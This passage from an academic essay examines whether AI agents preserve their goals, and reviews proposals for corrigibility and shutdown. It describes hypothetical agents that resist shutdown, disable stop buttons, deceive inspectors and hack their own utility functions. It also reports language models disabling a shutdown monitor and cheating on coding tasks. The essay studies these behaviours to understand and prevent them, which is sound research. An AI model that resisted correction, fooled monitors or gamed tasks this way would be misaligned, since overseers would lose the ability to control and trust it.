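Critics answer that she is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still intends to paint the wall and knows that she won't finish it unless she presses, so she is refusing to take a necessary means to her end.

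Southan, Ward and Semler anticipated this objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack a means your goal requires. Marian would be making a mistake if she threw away her brushes on the first evening while still intending to finish the wall. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. If Marian doesn't press, she sets herself up to leave the wall unfinished, but finishing it will no longer be her goal by then, so she never fails at a goal she has.

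The critics reply that this confuses failing to achieve a goal with failing to take the means to it. Either failure can happen without the other. If Marian never bought any paint and a neighbour happened to paint the wall blue, she would have got what she wanted but still have been irrational. If she did everything right and rain washed the paint off, she would have failed without being irrational. So Marian could have been irrational on the first day even though she did not fail to achieve her goal until the second.

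The reply also seems to excuse too much. Suppose a man with a degenerative illness intends his daughter to go to university. By the autumn he will have forgotten her and everything else he cares about now, and she can go only if he signs over his savings today. If he still intends her to go but won't sign, he is plainly refusing a necessary means, even though he will no longer have the goal when it fails. Southan, Ward and Semler could say that their exception covers only goals an agent gives up, and that the illness takes this man's goal from him. But Marian doesn't give up her goal either, since it disappears overnight.

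In the table of eight combinations, Marian spends the first evening in row 2, which both the narrow and the wide reading forbid. So line 4 is false if it covers cases like hers. (If she had paid a decorator to finish the job, she would not be in row 2, because the wall would no longer depend on her keeping the goal.)

### Deciding to lose a goal and changing one's mind

Now suppose Marian looks at the half-painted wall on the first evening and decides it looked better white. She no longer intends to paint it blue, so she doesn't press the button. This moves her to row 6, where she violates neither version of the requirement. It would be odd to say she ought to have stopped herself from changing her mind.

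Both versions of Marian do the same thing, but only the first refuses to do what her goal requires while she still has it. The same difference can arise when an agent edits itself. Suppose the freight agent can delete its goal of good service from a settings menu. If it does so while still intending to provide good service and knowing that the deletion will make the service worse, it is incoherent on both readings. But if it first reconsiders the goal and concludes that it isn't worth pursuing, it can lose the goal in reaching that conclusion, and so no longer have it when it deletes the menu entry.

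The argument from timing works for an agent that changes its goals, but it fails for an agent that arranges to have different goals later while still holding its current ones. AI theorists usually have the second case in mind. They picture an agent that is considering a change to its own code and judges that change, like any other action, by the goals it has at the time.

It is also harder to see why an agent would give up a final goal than a deadline. The freight agent could drop the Friday deadline because it also cared about other things, such as the price of the plane. An agent with several final goals may likewise give up one that keeps interfering with the others. But if an agent has only one final goal and judges everything by it, nothing else it cares about could count against that goal. Means-end rationality would permit the agent to drop the goal but give it no reason to.

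This doesn't refute Southan, Ward and Semler, who claim only that dropping a goal isn't irrational. Even if rationality allows an agent to drop a goal, other influences may still affect whether it does. An agent might lose a final goal through further training, through reflection on what is worth wanting, or by chance, and we could not infer from this that it was bad at matching means to ends.

Some people would add that part of having a goal is tending to keep it, much as some philosophers say that part of having a goal is tending to take the means to it. If the freight agent dropped every goal within a second of adopting it, we might well doubt that it had any. But a goal that lasts for years and then changes would meet this requirement.

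### Which goal keeps the score

In another example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. A critic who counts every refusal of cake as a failure would say she could have avoided this one by keeping the goal. Southan, Ward and Semler don't count it as a failure, because she no longer has the goal on Tuesday. Since both sides agree about what happens on Tuesday, their disagreement is about which goal we should use to judge it.

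An agent that plans ahead must also use some goal to score the future. Consider a machine that makes 10 paperclips a day and has two days left to run. It currently wants paperclips. Overnight, it can switch to wanting cakes, in which case it will bake 15 cakes on the second day. It can also switch to a goal so easy that any day at all earns 100 points, and then it will do nothing. Suppose that each paperclip is worth one point to an agent that wants paperclips, and each cake one point to an agent that wants cakes:

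| What it does overnight | What it makes in two days | Score by its present goal | Score by the goal it has each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its goal | 20 paperclips | 20 | 20 |
| Switches to cakes | 10 paperclips, 15 cakes | 10 | 25 |
| Switches to the easy goal | 10 paperclips | 10 | 110 |

An agent that scores the future by its present goal will keep that goal, while an agent that scores each day by the goal it will have on that day will switch to a goal that is easier to satisfy. Both agents predict the consequences correctly and choose whatever gets the highest score, so they are equally good at matching means to ends. Making them more intelligent would only help the first find better ways to keep its goal and the second find better ways to change its goal.

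Some critics think that Southan, Ward and Semler must have a third agent in mind, one that looks only one day ahead. This agent expects 10 paperclips whatever it does, so it doesn't care whether it switches goals. Planning for even one more day would make an agent with a fixed standard keep its goal. Southan denies that the argument assumes short-sightedness or any particular way of scoring. The claim is that the 10 paperclips the machine never makes are not a loss by any goal it has on the second day. But if the machine decides on the first night using the goal it has then, it will count them as a loss and will not switch.

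*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual argument that a utility function is final, and makes two of its conditions explicit. The agent must be purely fixated on maximising the function and intelligent enough to predict which of its actions would alter it. Greater capability helps an agent meet the second condition, but whether it meets the first depends on how it works, and even a very capable agent might not.

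### A theorem about agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, stated Omohundro's argument mathematically and looked for conditions in which it fails. In one of their models, the agent's every action both does something in the world and selects the utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent then observes what happens and acts again. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later ones by multiplying them by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step it has to wait.

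Let u with a subscript stand for the utility function the agent has at a given step, and let h(k) be everything that has happened up to and including step k. At step t, an agent that uses its present goal maximises the expected value of

Σ γ^(k−t) × u_t(h(k))

and an agent that uses its future goals maximises the expected value of

Σ γ^(k−t) × u_(k+1)(h(k))

where both sums run over every step k from t onwards. In the first formula the subscript on u stays at t, so the agent judges every later step by the goal it has now. In the second formula the subscript moves forward with the steps.

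They compare three agents, which also differ in whether they foresee how a new goal would change their behaviour:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Foresees changes in its own behaviour? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goals it will have | makes no difference | adopts a goal that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | its present goal | no | doesn't care whether it modifies itself |
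| Realistic | its present goal | yes | makes only changes that are harmless by its present goal |

The hedonistic agent can get the highest possible score by adopting a utility function that equals 1 whatever happens. Its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function with one like this. The program then stops caring about chess. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores, but it might instead be indifferent to being switched off.

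The ignorant agent judges its options by the right standard but mispredicts their outcomes. In the paperclip example, it would expect 20 paperclips from each of the three options, because it assumes it will keep making paperclips whatever goal it installs. It therefore has no reason to avoid the cake goal and might adopt it by accident.

The result for the realistic agent supports Omohundro's view. If such an agent starts out acting optimally, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original goal, in every situation it actually reaches. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard had earlier shown that an agent can act optimally without modifying itself, and Everitt and colleagues show that harmful self-modification is never optimal.

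This is a real theorem about goal preservation, but it depends mainly on the assumption that the agent judges the future by its present goal. The paper calls such agents "realistic", and describes it as "nearly tautological" that they do well by their original goal. In the paper's analysis, an agent built to maximise its utility at each step as it comes, as in reinforcement learning, has an incentive to modify itself. So a designer can't rely on intelligence alone to produce a realistic agent.

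The theorem also protects only the agent's behaviour, not the exact content of its goal. Suppose the freight agent wants to deliver on time without ever bribing anyone, and is certain that it will never meet an official who takes bribes. The theorem allows it to delete the part about bribery, because it could go on acting as before. But if it was wrong and did meet such an official, it might pay a bribe that its original goal ruled out.

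Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent's goals affect the world only through its actions, so nobody can look inside the agent and treat it differently because of what it wants. Without this assumption, an agent can sometimes serve its present goal by giving it up.

### When an agent serves its goal by changing it

Suppose a blackmailer threatens to destroy the freight company's warehouse unless the agent pays. Paying may serve the agent's present goals better than losing the warehouse, and a blackmailer who knows this has a reason to make the threat. But if the agent first alters itself so that it hates giving in to blackmail more than anything else, and can prove that it has done so, the threat becomes pointless. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a similar case, in which an agent comes to value retribution for its own sake, however much it loses by retaliating, and shows others the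 change to deter them.

An agent may also change its goals to get through an inspection. Imagine a system that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and doesn't care what happens to people. Its programmers are about to examine it. If it keeps its goal and fools them, it could make a billion paperclips, but if they find out what it wants, they will shut it down before it makes any. It could instead actually adopt the goal of making paperclips without harming anyone, pass the inspection honestly and make a million. It can expect to make more paperclips by keeping its goal only if the chance of fooling the programmers is above one in a thousand. If the chance is lower, the system will change its goal, and it will not change back even when it becomes powerful enough to do as it likes, because it will no longer want to.

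The example shows that a realistic agent can give up a final goal for good reasons of its own, and that people have some influence over an agent's goals when they can see them. But with figures like these, the programmers' inspection must be almost perfect before the agent would rather change its goal honestly than deceive them.

Omohundro mentions less dramatic cases in which a system would change its goals. A system that becomes very poor might accept payment for modifying its goals to promote a marketer's products. A defeated military system would rather be modified, keeping some of its original goals, than be destroyed, and a criminal system might agree to care about the law to avoid being locked up. Storing a goal can also use up resources, so an agent may discard any part it doesn't expect to need. A few goals refer to themselves. If an agent wants the utility function stored inside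 it to have the value zero for as long as possible, it can do best by overwriting that function.

Bostrom adds the case of agents that have preferences about their own goals, such as someone who wants to become more compassionate. He also considers people who decide to have a child expecting that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even though they may not care much about children now.

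Omohundro describes these situations as rare and artificial, which seems right for the goal that refers to itself. But blackmail, payment and inspection all depend on other people reacting to what the agent wants, and developers routinely test AI systems and retrain those whose behaviour they dislike. An AI system may therefore meet such situations far more often than a robot playing chess alone. How often they would lead it to change its goals depends mostly on how well others can tell what its goals are.

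### Goals drawn at random

The exceptions might still be outnumbered. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks whether an agent is more likely than not to preserve its desires, given that we know nothing about what they are. He represents the desires by assigning a random number to each way the world could turn out. The numbers are independent of one another and have the same expected value, and each is as likely to be above that value by a given amount as below it by the same amount.

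In a single choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the actions are. But Gallow does find a bias when an action affects later choices, as keeping one's desires does.

Suppose the freight agent will have to choose between road and rail next week. Today it can keep its desires or adopt new ones that are certain to make it choose road. If it cares only about how the goods travel, it never does better by changing its desires. It is equally likely to prefer road or rail now. If it prefers road, changing makes no difference, and if it prefers rail, it does better to keep the desires it has.

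Now suppose that it may also care about whether its desires change. Three outcomes are then relevant:

- It keeps its desires and chooses road.
- It keeps its desires and chooses rail.
- It changes its desires and chooses road.

If the agent keeps its desires, it can pick whichever of the first two outcomes it likes better, so it will change its desires only if it likes the third best. Gallow concludes that the agent is more than 50% likely to keep its desires. If we also assume that the three numbers come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, and the chance that the agent keeps its desires is two thirds. With ten forms of transport to choose from next week, the chance would be ten elevenths.

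Gallow calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of things that almost any agent would pursue, but he doesn't think it holds for every decision. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes it want only to press the left one. If the agent acts on its desires, it will alternate and press the left button twice in four turns. If it refused to let its desires change, it would have to keep pressing the right button and would never press the left one.

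Gallow's conclusion also depends on the assumption that the agent's desires are random. He adopts it because Bostrom argues that we can't infer what an agent wants from its intelligence, but he thinks it is fair to object that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want something picked at random. Gallow also assumes that the agent expects to act on whatever desires it has next week. If it could bind itself today to choose rail next week, it would have less to fear from a change in its desires.

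### From useful to worth pursuing

Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom runs together: that having something would help an agent achieve its ends, and that it would be rational for the agent to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, yet most people don't try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up most of their time and probably fail. People who say that an AI "will be incentivised" to do something may be making either claim, and the first is much easier to defend.

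The same gap exists for goal preservation. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will tamper with the freight agent's goals this year, and that the tampering would cost £5,000 by the agent's present standards. The expected loss is £50. If guarding against tampering costs £200, the agent will leave its goals unguarded, even though it would rather keep them.

How hard an agent works to keep its goals depends on how far into the future those goals reach, how likely they are to change and what it costs to protect them. An agent with plans for the next thousand years would lose a lot if its goals changed tomorrow, and it might use much of its resources to prevent that. An agent whose only aim is to get one crate to Anchorage has almost nothing to protect once the crate is on the ship. Gallow points out that even the claim that a very capable agent could protect its goals at low cost assumes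 something about the agent's desires, because a cost is just something the agent doesn't want.

### Norms of persistence

The means-end requirement concerns an agent's attitudes at one time. If rationality also had a requirement linking Monday's goals to Wednesday's, an agent that was coherent on each day could still break it by changing its goals in between. The simplest version would be that if you intend something on Monday, you must still intend it on Wednesday. Almost nobody accepts this, because it would forbid people to change their minds.

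Broome defends only a minimal requirement of this kind, which is not to lose an intention by forgetting it. The freight agent violates this requirement if it stops trying to reach Anchorage because it forgot the job, but not if it reconsidered and decided against the job. Intentions also settle what we will do and keep us from pursuing conflicting plans, but Broome thinks the rational pressures on us at each moment can explain this without further requirements across time.

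One objection to his view concerns options that an agent can't compare. Suppose the freight agent has a preferential gap between Anchorage and Fairbanks as sites for its depot. It decides on Anchorage on Monday, Fairbanks on Tuesday and Anchorage again on Wednesday. It forgets nothing, and its intentions are coherent every day, but after a month of switching it still has no site. Broome's requirement doesn't seem to explain what is wrong with this. EJT's policy of never choosing something worse than an option one has turned down wouldn't stop the switching at first, since neither site is worse than the other. It would stop the agent only once switching had cost it something, such as a deposit on the land in Anchorage.

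Bratman's account of planning offers a more demanding norm, that agents should normally treat a decision as settled unless they have some reason to reopen it. Both the month of switching and giving up a final goal on a whim violate this norm. But an agent could be excellent at finding means to its goals and still not follow this norm.

Both norms also allow agents to change their goals for a reason. If the freight agent followed Bratman's norm, it would stick with Anchorage however many idle second thoughts it had, but it would move the depot if the harbour silted up.

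## Goals that are conditional or open to revision

A freight agent that would move its depot if the harbour silted up has a flexible goal. People who want AI systems to have flexible or correctable goals may mean several different things, and an agent can protect some flexible goals as stubbornly as it would a rigid one.

### Four ways a goal can give way

Suppose that by Wednesday the agent has stopped trying to get a crate to Anchorage by Friday. Its goal may have included a condition. If it aimed to deliver by Friday unless the customer cancelled, and the customer has cancelled, it can stop without changing its goal.

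The agent may instead have held the goal only while some reason for it lasted. For example, it may have aimed to deliver by Friday, with no exceptions in the goal itself, because the customer had planned a repair for Saturday. When the customer postponed the repair, the agent dropped the goal.

Or the goal may have been open to revision. Suppose the agent valued punctuality for its own sake. After a year of taking expensive flights, it reconsiders and decides that punctuality doesn't deserve so much weight.

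Finally, the agent may have been uncertain what its goal was. It wanted to do whatever its owner preferred, and it thought she preferred speed. When she complains about the bills, it learns that she would rather save money. It still wants to do what she prefers, but it now has a better idea of what that is.

Means-end coherence concerns only a single time, so it forbids none of these:

| Kind of goal | What means-end coherence says | Can a single utility function represent it? |
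|---|---|---|
| Has a condition in its content | Permits it, and requires necessary means to it as to any other end | Yes, by scoring the outcomes in which the condition is met as well as those in which it isn't |
| Lasts only as long as a reason for it | Permits the agent to drop it when the reason goes, but doesn't require this | Yes, if the reason is something else the agent wants |
| Open to revision on reflection | Permits revision but doesn't favour it | Only if some deeper standard stays fixed throughout |
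| Uncertain | Permits it, and favours asking if the agent believes that it must ask to succeed | Yes, by weighting each possible goal by its probability |

An agent that kept the Friday deadline after the customer postponed the repair would be spending resources on something that no longer served any purpose, but it would not be means-end incoherent. A utility function can represent an agent that drops the deadline, because the function places no weight on Friday as such.

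Revised goals are harder to represent than conditional ones. If the agent ranks outcomes one way in March and another way in April, no single ranking fits both months. A function could give the highest score to the history in which the agent loves punctuality until April and then stops, but it would only redescribe what happened, like the function that a twitching robot maximises.

### A coffee machine with a stop button

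*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose a machine scores 1 for fetching coffee and 0 if someone stops it first, and there is a 0.3 chance that someone will press its stop button. If it leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.7. Disabling the button subtracts 0.1 from its score but guarantees that it fetches the coffee, so it disables the button and scores 0.9.

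Whether changing the goal to "fetch coffee unless told to stop" solves the problem depends on how the new goal scores being stopped. If being stopped still scores 0, the calculation is the same as before. The machine would obey the button if anyone pressed it, but it would disable the button so that nobody could. If being stopped also scores 1, leaving the button alone is worth 1 and disabling it is worth 0.9, so the machine leaves it alone.

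Even then, the machine is not always indifferent to the button. Suppose the kitchen may be out of coffee, so the machine has only a 0.8 chance of success if nobody stops it. Being stopped, which scores 1, is now better than carrying on, which is worth 0.8. If the machine does nothing about the button, its expected score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, so it would give up as much as 0.14 of expected score to get someone to press it. To prevent this, its designers would have to keep the score for being stopped exactly equal to the value of carrying on, which changes whenever the machine learns something about the coffee. A condition in a goal can settle what the agent should do once the condition is met, but it does not by itself make the agent indifferent to whether the condition is met.

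Elliott Thornley has proved a general result of this kind, which Thorstad (2026) examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent reasons backwards from later choices and doesn't mind tampering with the shutdown button in itself. Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

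Thorstad objects that this leaves out the effect of being asked. When his dog picks up something foul on a walk, the dog would rather eat it than not, but once Thorstad tells him to drop it, he would rather drop it. A request can also change an agent's beliefs. Suppose a shout of "stop" makes the coffee machine believe there is a one in five chance that it is about to scald someone, and it values that outcome at −10. Carrying on is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so it would rather stop and score 0. A request also changes the machine's options, because carrying on now means defying someone, and an agent that cares about human preferences will count that as a reason to stop.

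This is a good reply for agents that care about more than coffee, and Thorstad argues that people who expect catastrophe need to show why an advanced AI would not care about other things too. But being willing to stop when asked gives an agent no reason to let people ask. A dog that always drops things on command may still learn to eat them where its owner can't see. The agent has to care about what people want, not just obey the requests that reach it.

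### A goal constructed to accept updates

Hudson looks for a goal that avoids both of the coffee machine's faults. In his main example, an agent crossing a grid to reach a target has to pass a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. A button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. If designers penalise the agent for refusing requests, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it loops back over the tile to trigger more.

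Hudson calls a goal "corrigible" if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes to its goal that people request through designated channels. He treats shutdown as one such change. His "corrigibility transformation" takes an existing goal and constructs a corrigible one from it:

1. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost. Every action now comes in two versions, one that refuses updates and one that accepts them. An agent with the original goal would no longer need to spend anything on disabling a button.
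2. Reward the agent only for its present action. The reward is a prediction of how well that action will serve the original goal in the long run.
3. Make this prediction as though the agent were refusing updates, even when it is accepting them.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

If Q stands for the predicted value under the original goal, the reward for an action a is:

Q(a, refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts updates

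Q(a, refusing updates) if it refuses them

With a bonus of 0.01, the original coffee machine's options look like this:

| What the machine does | Score under the original goal | Score under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone and refuses to stop | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves the button alone and accepts being stopped | 0.7 | 1.01 |
| Disables the button and would refuse to stop | 0.9 | 0.9 |
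| Disables the button and would accept being stopped | 0.9 | 0.91 |

Under the new goal, the machine has reason to leave the button alone and accept being stopped. It also gains nothing by provoking someone to press the button, because it gets the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not anyone presses it.

The argument for goal preservation assumes that the agent has a final goal it can still advance in the future. Hudson's agent has no such goal, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Its choices still take the future into account, because the predictions do, but it only wants to choose an action that scores well now. It loses nothing if its goal changes tomorrow. The agent also receives its reward when it selects an action, before carrying it out, so the action can't increase the reward by tampering with how the goal works.

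Hudson proves that an agent with the new goal acts as it would with the original, except that it accepts updates, and that it performs no worse as long as nobody requests an update. He also tested the new goal on simple learning agents. In one grid, the agent could disable two kinds of shutdown tile, but only one kind was a designated channel. Agents with the transformed goal usually disabled only the kind that wasn't, as intended, while agents trained in more standard ways almost never did this.

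In another test, Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it noticed. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When he described the transformed goal in their instructions, this fell to 1%. The models had become much more willing to accept correction, but they still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, no less often than before.

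The proposal has other limits. It doesn't discourage an agent from blocking updates when doing so wouldn't set back its current goal. If the coffee machine can put its tray anywhere on the counter, it has no reason to avoid putting the tray on top of the button. Designers therefore have to ensure that interference sets back the agent's goal at least slightly. The transformation also works only for what Hudson calls "basic" goals, which place no value on the agent's goals staying as they are. An agent that wanted to keep its goals as an end in itself would carry this desire over into the new goal. Finally, an agent may do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

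Hudson extends the method to agents that build other agents, by penalising them for creating any that aren't corrigible. But his proof assumes that designers know which actions would create such agents. The proof is also about what a goal rewards, and Hudson accepts that nobody can be certain what goals a neural network will learn from those rewards.

### Having no preference about when to stop

Thornley instead proposes to use preferential gaps, in which an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. If the coffee machine is indifferent to being stopped, the slightest change in its prospects will make it prefer to prevent or cause a press of the stop button. If it has a large enough preferential gap, it would still have no preference after such changes.

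On this proposal, an agent has preferences only between histories in which it shuts down after the same amount of time. Whether the machine runs for ten minutes or an hour, it prefers more coffee to less in that time. But it has no preference between any ten-minute history and any hour-long one, however much coffee either contains.

We can apply this to the original machine, which scores 0 if someone stops it. Suppose that disabling the button usually works, but leaves a small chance that someone will stop the machine anyway:

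| | Score if someone stops it | Score if nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 0 | 1 |
| Disables the button | −0.1 | 0.9 |

Disabling the button makes a long history more likely, but it leaves the machine 0.1 worse off whichever history it gets. Since the machine has no preference between short and long histories, it won't accept a loss to make either more likely, so it leaves the button alone. Thornley compares such agents to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die. Such a person might save for the future, but wouldn't spend anything on living longer.

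No utility function can represent all of this agent's preferences, because they have gaps. But the agent can still maximise expected utility among histories of a given length. And if it never chooses anything worse than an option it has turned down, it need not lose anything by keeping the gaps.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in this way. As Thorstad explains, the agents collect coins on a grid, where they can press a button to make the game longer. The training encourages them to vary how long their games last. To measure how evenly they do this, the researchers use a formula for neutrality, where Pr(l) is the chance that a game has length l:

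Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

When a game has two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer game nine times out of ten scores about 0.47. The researchers also measure usefulness, the coins an agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

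Thorstad thinks an agent can be perfectly useful by this definition while doing much worse than it could. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An agent that picks each length half the time and never misses a coin has perfect usefulness, but it averages only 50.5 coins, while one that always chose the long game would get 100. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not having paid their taxes whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that paying makes jail less likely. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

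The same feature can make an agent reckless. Suppose smuggling would earn the freight agent slightly more profit for any given length of time it ran, but would almost certainly lead its owner to shut it down. A neutral agent doesn't count the shutdown as a reason not to smuggle. Thornley accepts this, and replies that the owner can shut the agent down and retrain it to be averse to smuggling itself. This reply is reasonable when the first offence does little harm, but less so when the damage is irreparable.

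Hudson adds that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. It compares its options for each possible length of its future without considering how likely that length is, so a long future that is almost impossible can still affect what it does.

### Uncertainty about what people want

An agent that is unsure of its goal may welcome a stop button as a source of information. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this argument in 2017 with a model called the Off-Switch Game. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains the argument with Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice.

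Suppose Rob, an AI assistant that wants whatever is best for Alice, is deciding whether to book her a hotel. It thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. Otherwise Rob does nothing, which is worth 0. The expected value of asking is therefore 0.6 × 30 = 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, if Alice's answers always match what she wants, Rob never expects to do worse by deferring to her.

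Benavoli and colleagues treat shutdown as a special case of a similar game. They pair every act with an instruction to shut down or not, and the agent receives this instruction along with the evidence of what people prefer.

Neth shows how much the result depends on Alice's answers being accurate. Suppose Rob is more confident, and thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her. Booking without asking is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob has only a slight reason to ask. If there is a chance ε that her answer is wrong, because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself, the value of deferring becomes:

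0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 when ε exceeds about 1.2%, so one wrong answer in eighty is enough to make Rob book the hotel without asking. Lowering the error rate helps only up to a point, because a more confident Rob would stop deferring at the lower rate too.

Rob can still value information. If it could hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself, it would never expect to lose by listening. Deferring, by contrast, commits Rob to doing what she says. With a 2% error rate, Rob would book the hotel whatever she answered, so listening would do no harm but wouldn't change its decision.

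Neth argues that some agents may not want new information, even when it is free. The theorem that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will revise its probabilities correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. Revising probabilities perfectly can also take more computation than any real system has, so a well-informed agent should allow for its own mistakes.

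Neth grants that it looks reasonable for Rob to ignore Alice when she is probably mistaken, if Rob's initial probabilities are reasonable. But designers turned to uncertainty about the goal because they found the right goal hard to specify, and the right initial probabilities may be just as hard to specify. Suppose Rob is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. It would not reassure us to learn that Rob had considered asking us first.

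Hudson points out another limit of the Off-Switch Game, which assumes an agent that already wants to satisfy human preferences. The freight agent's owner would first have to make it care about what she wants. Such an agent is open to learning what people prefer, but its underlying goal is as fixed as a paperclip maximiser's. If Rob ever became certain about the hotel, it would gain nothing by asking.

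### Whether intelligence includes revising ends

These proposals treat flexibility as something designers have to build. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that an agent with human-like intelligence would be able to revise its goals anyway. They say that a standard argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, concerns general intelligence, the broad kind that people have. The other premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, on which intelligence and final goals can vary independently. They accept this for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to given ends. But they point out that people can reflect on their ends and change them, and ask why a general intelligence couldn't do the same.

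Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the program AlphaGo, whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Writers who fear such a system expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary. If the system can think about its power supply as well as the game, it should also be able to ask whether winning matters.

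They also compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general still wants to win the war, so only his subordinate goals change, which Bostrom also expects. The example would support their conclusion only if the general asked whether the war was worth winning.

Totschnig, in *Fully autonomous AI*, reaches a similar view by considering autonomy. Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous if it can work out how to carry out a purpose people have given it, whereas philosophers usually mean that an agent chooses its own purpose. Totschnig argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself might well change its final goal.

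He thinks an agent's values would guide such changes. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* considers how a computer might do this. A program could rank serving humanity above making paperclips, so that it moves on to another product once people have enough paperclips. It would look flexible, but its top goal would stay fixed. The paper adds that no agent can have a perfect model of the world, so even one that tried to keep its goal might change it by mistake. This gives us reason to expect some goals to change, though not to improve.

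Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, but replies that the AI would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser would therefore switch to preserving ecosystems only in special cases, such as when a more powerful AI offers it a mountain of paperclips for doing so.

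Häggström also denies that the Go player is missing any thoughts. It can consider the claim that killing everyone would be bad even if this made no difference to its games. But if, for this agent, "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the claim is false, and an intelligent agent should reject it, just as it should reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-maximising machine couldn't simply see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that if the machine switched goals for this reason, it never had the simple goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, by some deeper measure of worth. On this account, the switch only looks like a revision, because the original goal already included the condition for it.

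This reply makes goal preservation hard to test. If every change of mind shows that the agent had a different goal from the start, no behaviour could count as giving up a final goal, and we can learn the agent's real goal only after it has acted. But Häggström is right that reflection needs some standard for judging goals. Müller and Cannon show that a general intelligence could ask whether winning at Go matters, but they don't show what would lead it to answer no. People often judge one of their final goals by the others, and an agent with several final goals could do the same. An agent that cared only about Go would have no other goal to judge it by.

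Häggström allows one exception, if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then be moved to follow. He doubts that such truths exist, but admits that his reply to Lindenfors is partly circular. In that reply he assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of any kind, which such truths would rule out.

He credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with a view between these extremes. We can think of an agent's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if every intelligent agent discovers and follows the same moral truths. There might instead be a limited number of endpoints, some much better for us than others. Designers would then have to choose a starting goal by working out where reflection would lead the agent.

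## What experiments on language models show

Designers can choose a starting goal in this way only if they can tell what goals a system has. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to measure the preferences of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI agents. Most of these experiments test whether a model's preferences are consistent, usually by asking it to make many choices, each between two options. A few test whether a model keeps the same goal through a long task, and hardly any test means-end coherence.

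### Fitting utilities to answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from getting a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

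A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so they let the utility of each outcome vary randomly around an average. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability that the model chooses x over y is:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a kayak has an average utility of 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. The researchers looked for the averages and variances that best matched a model's answers, then tested how well these predicted its other choices.

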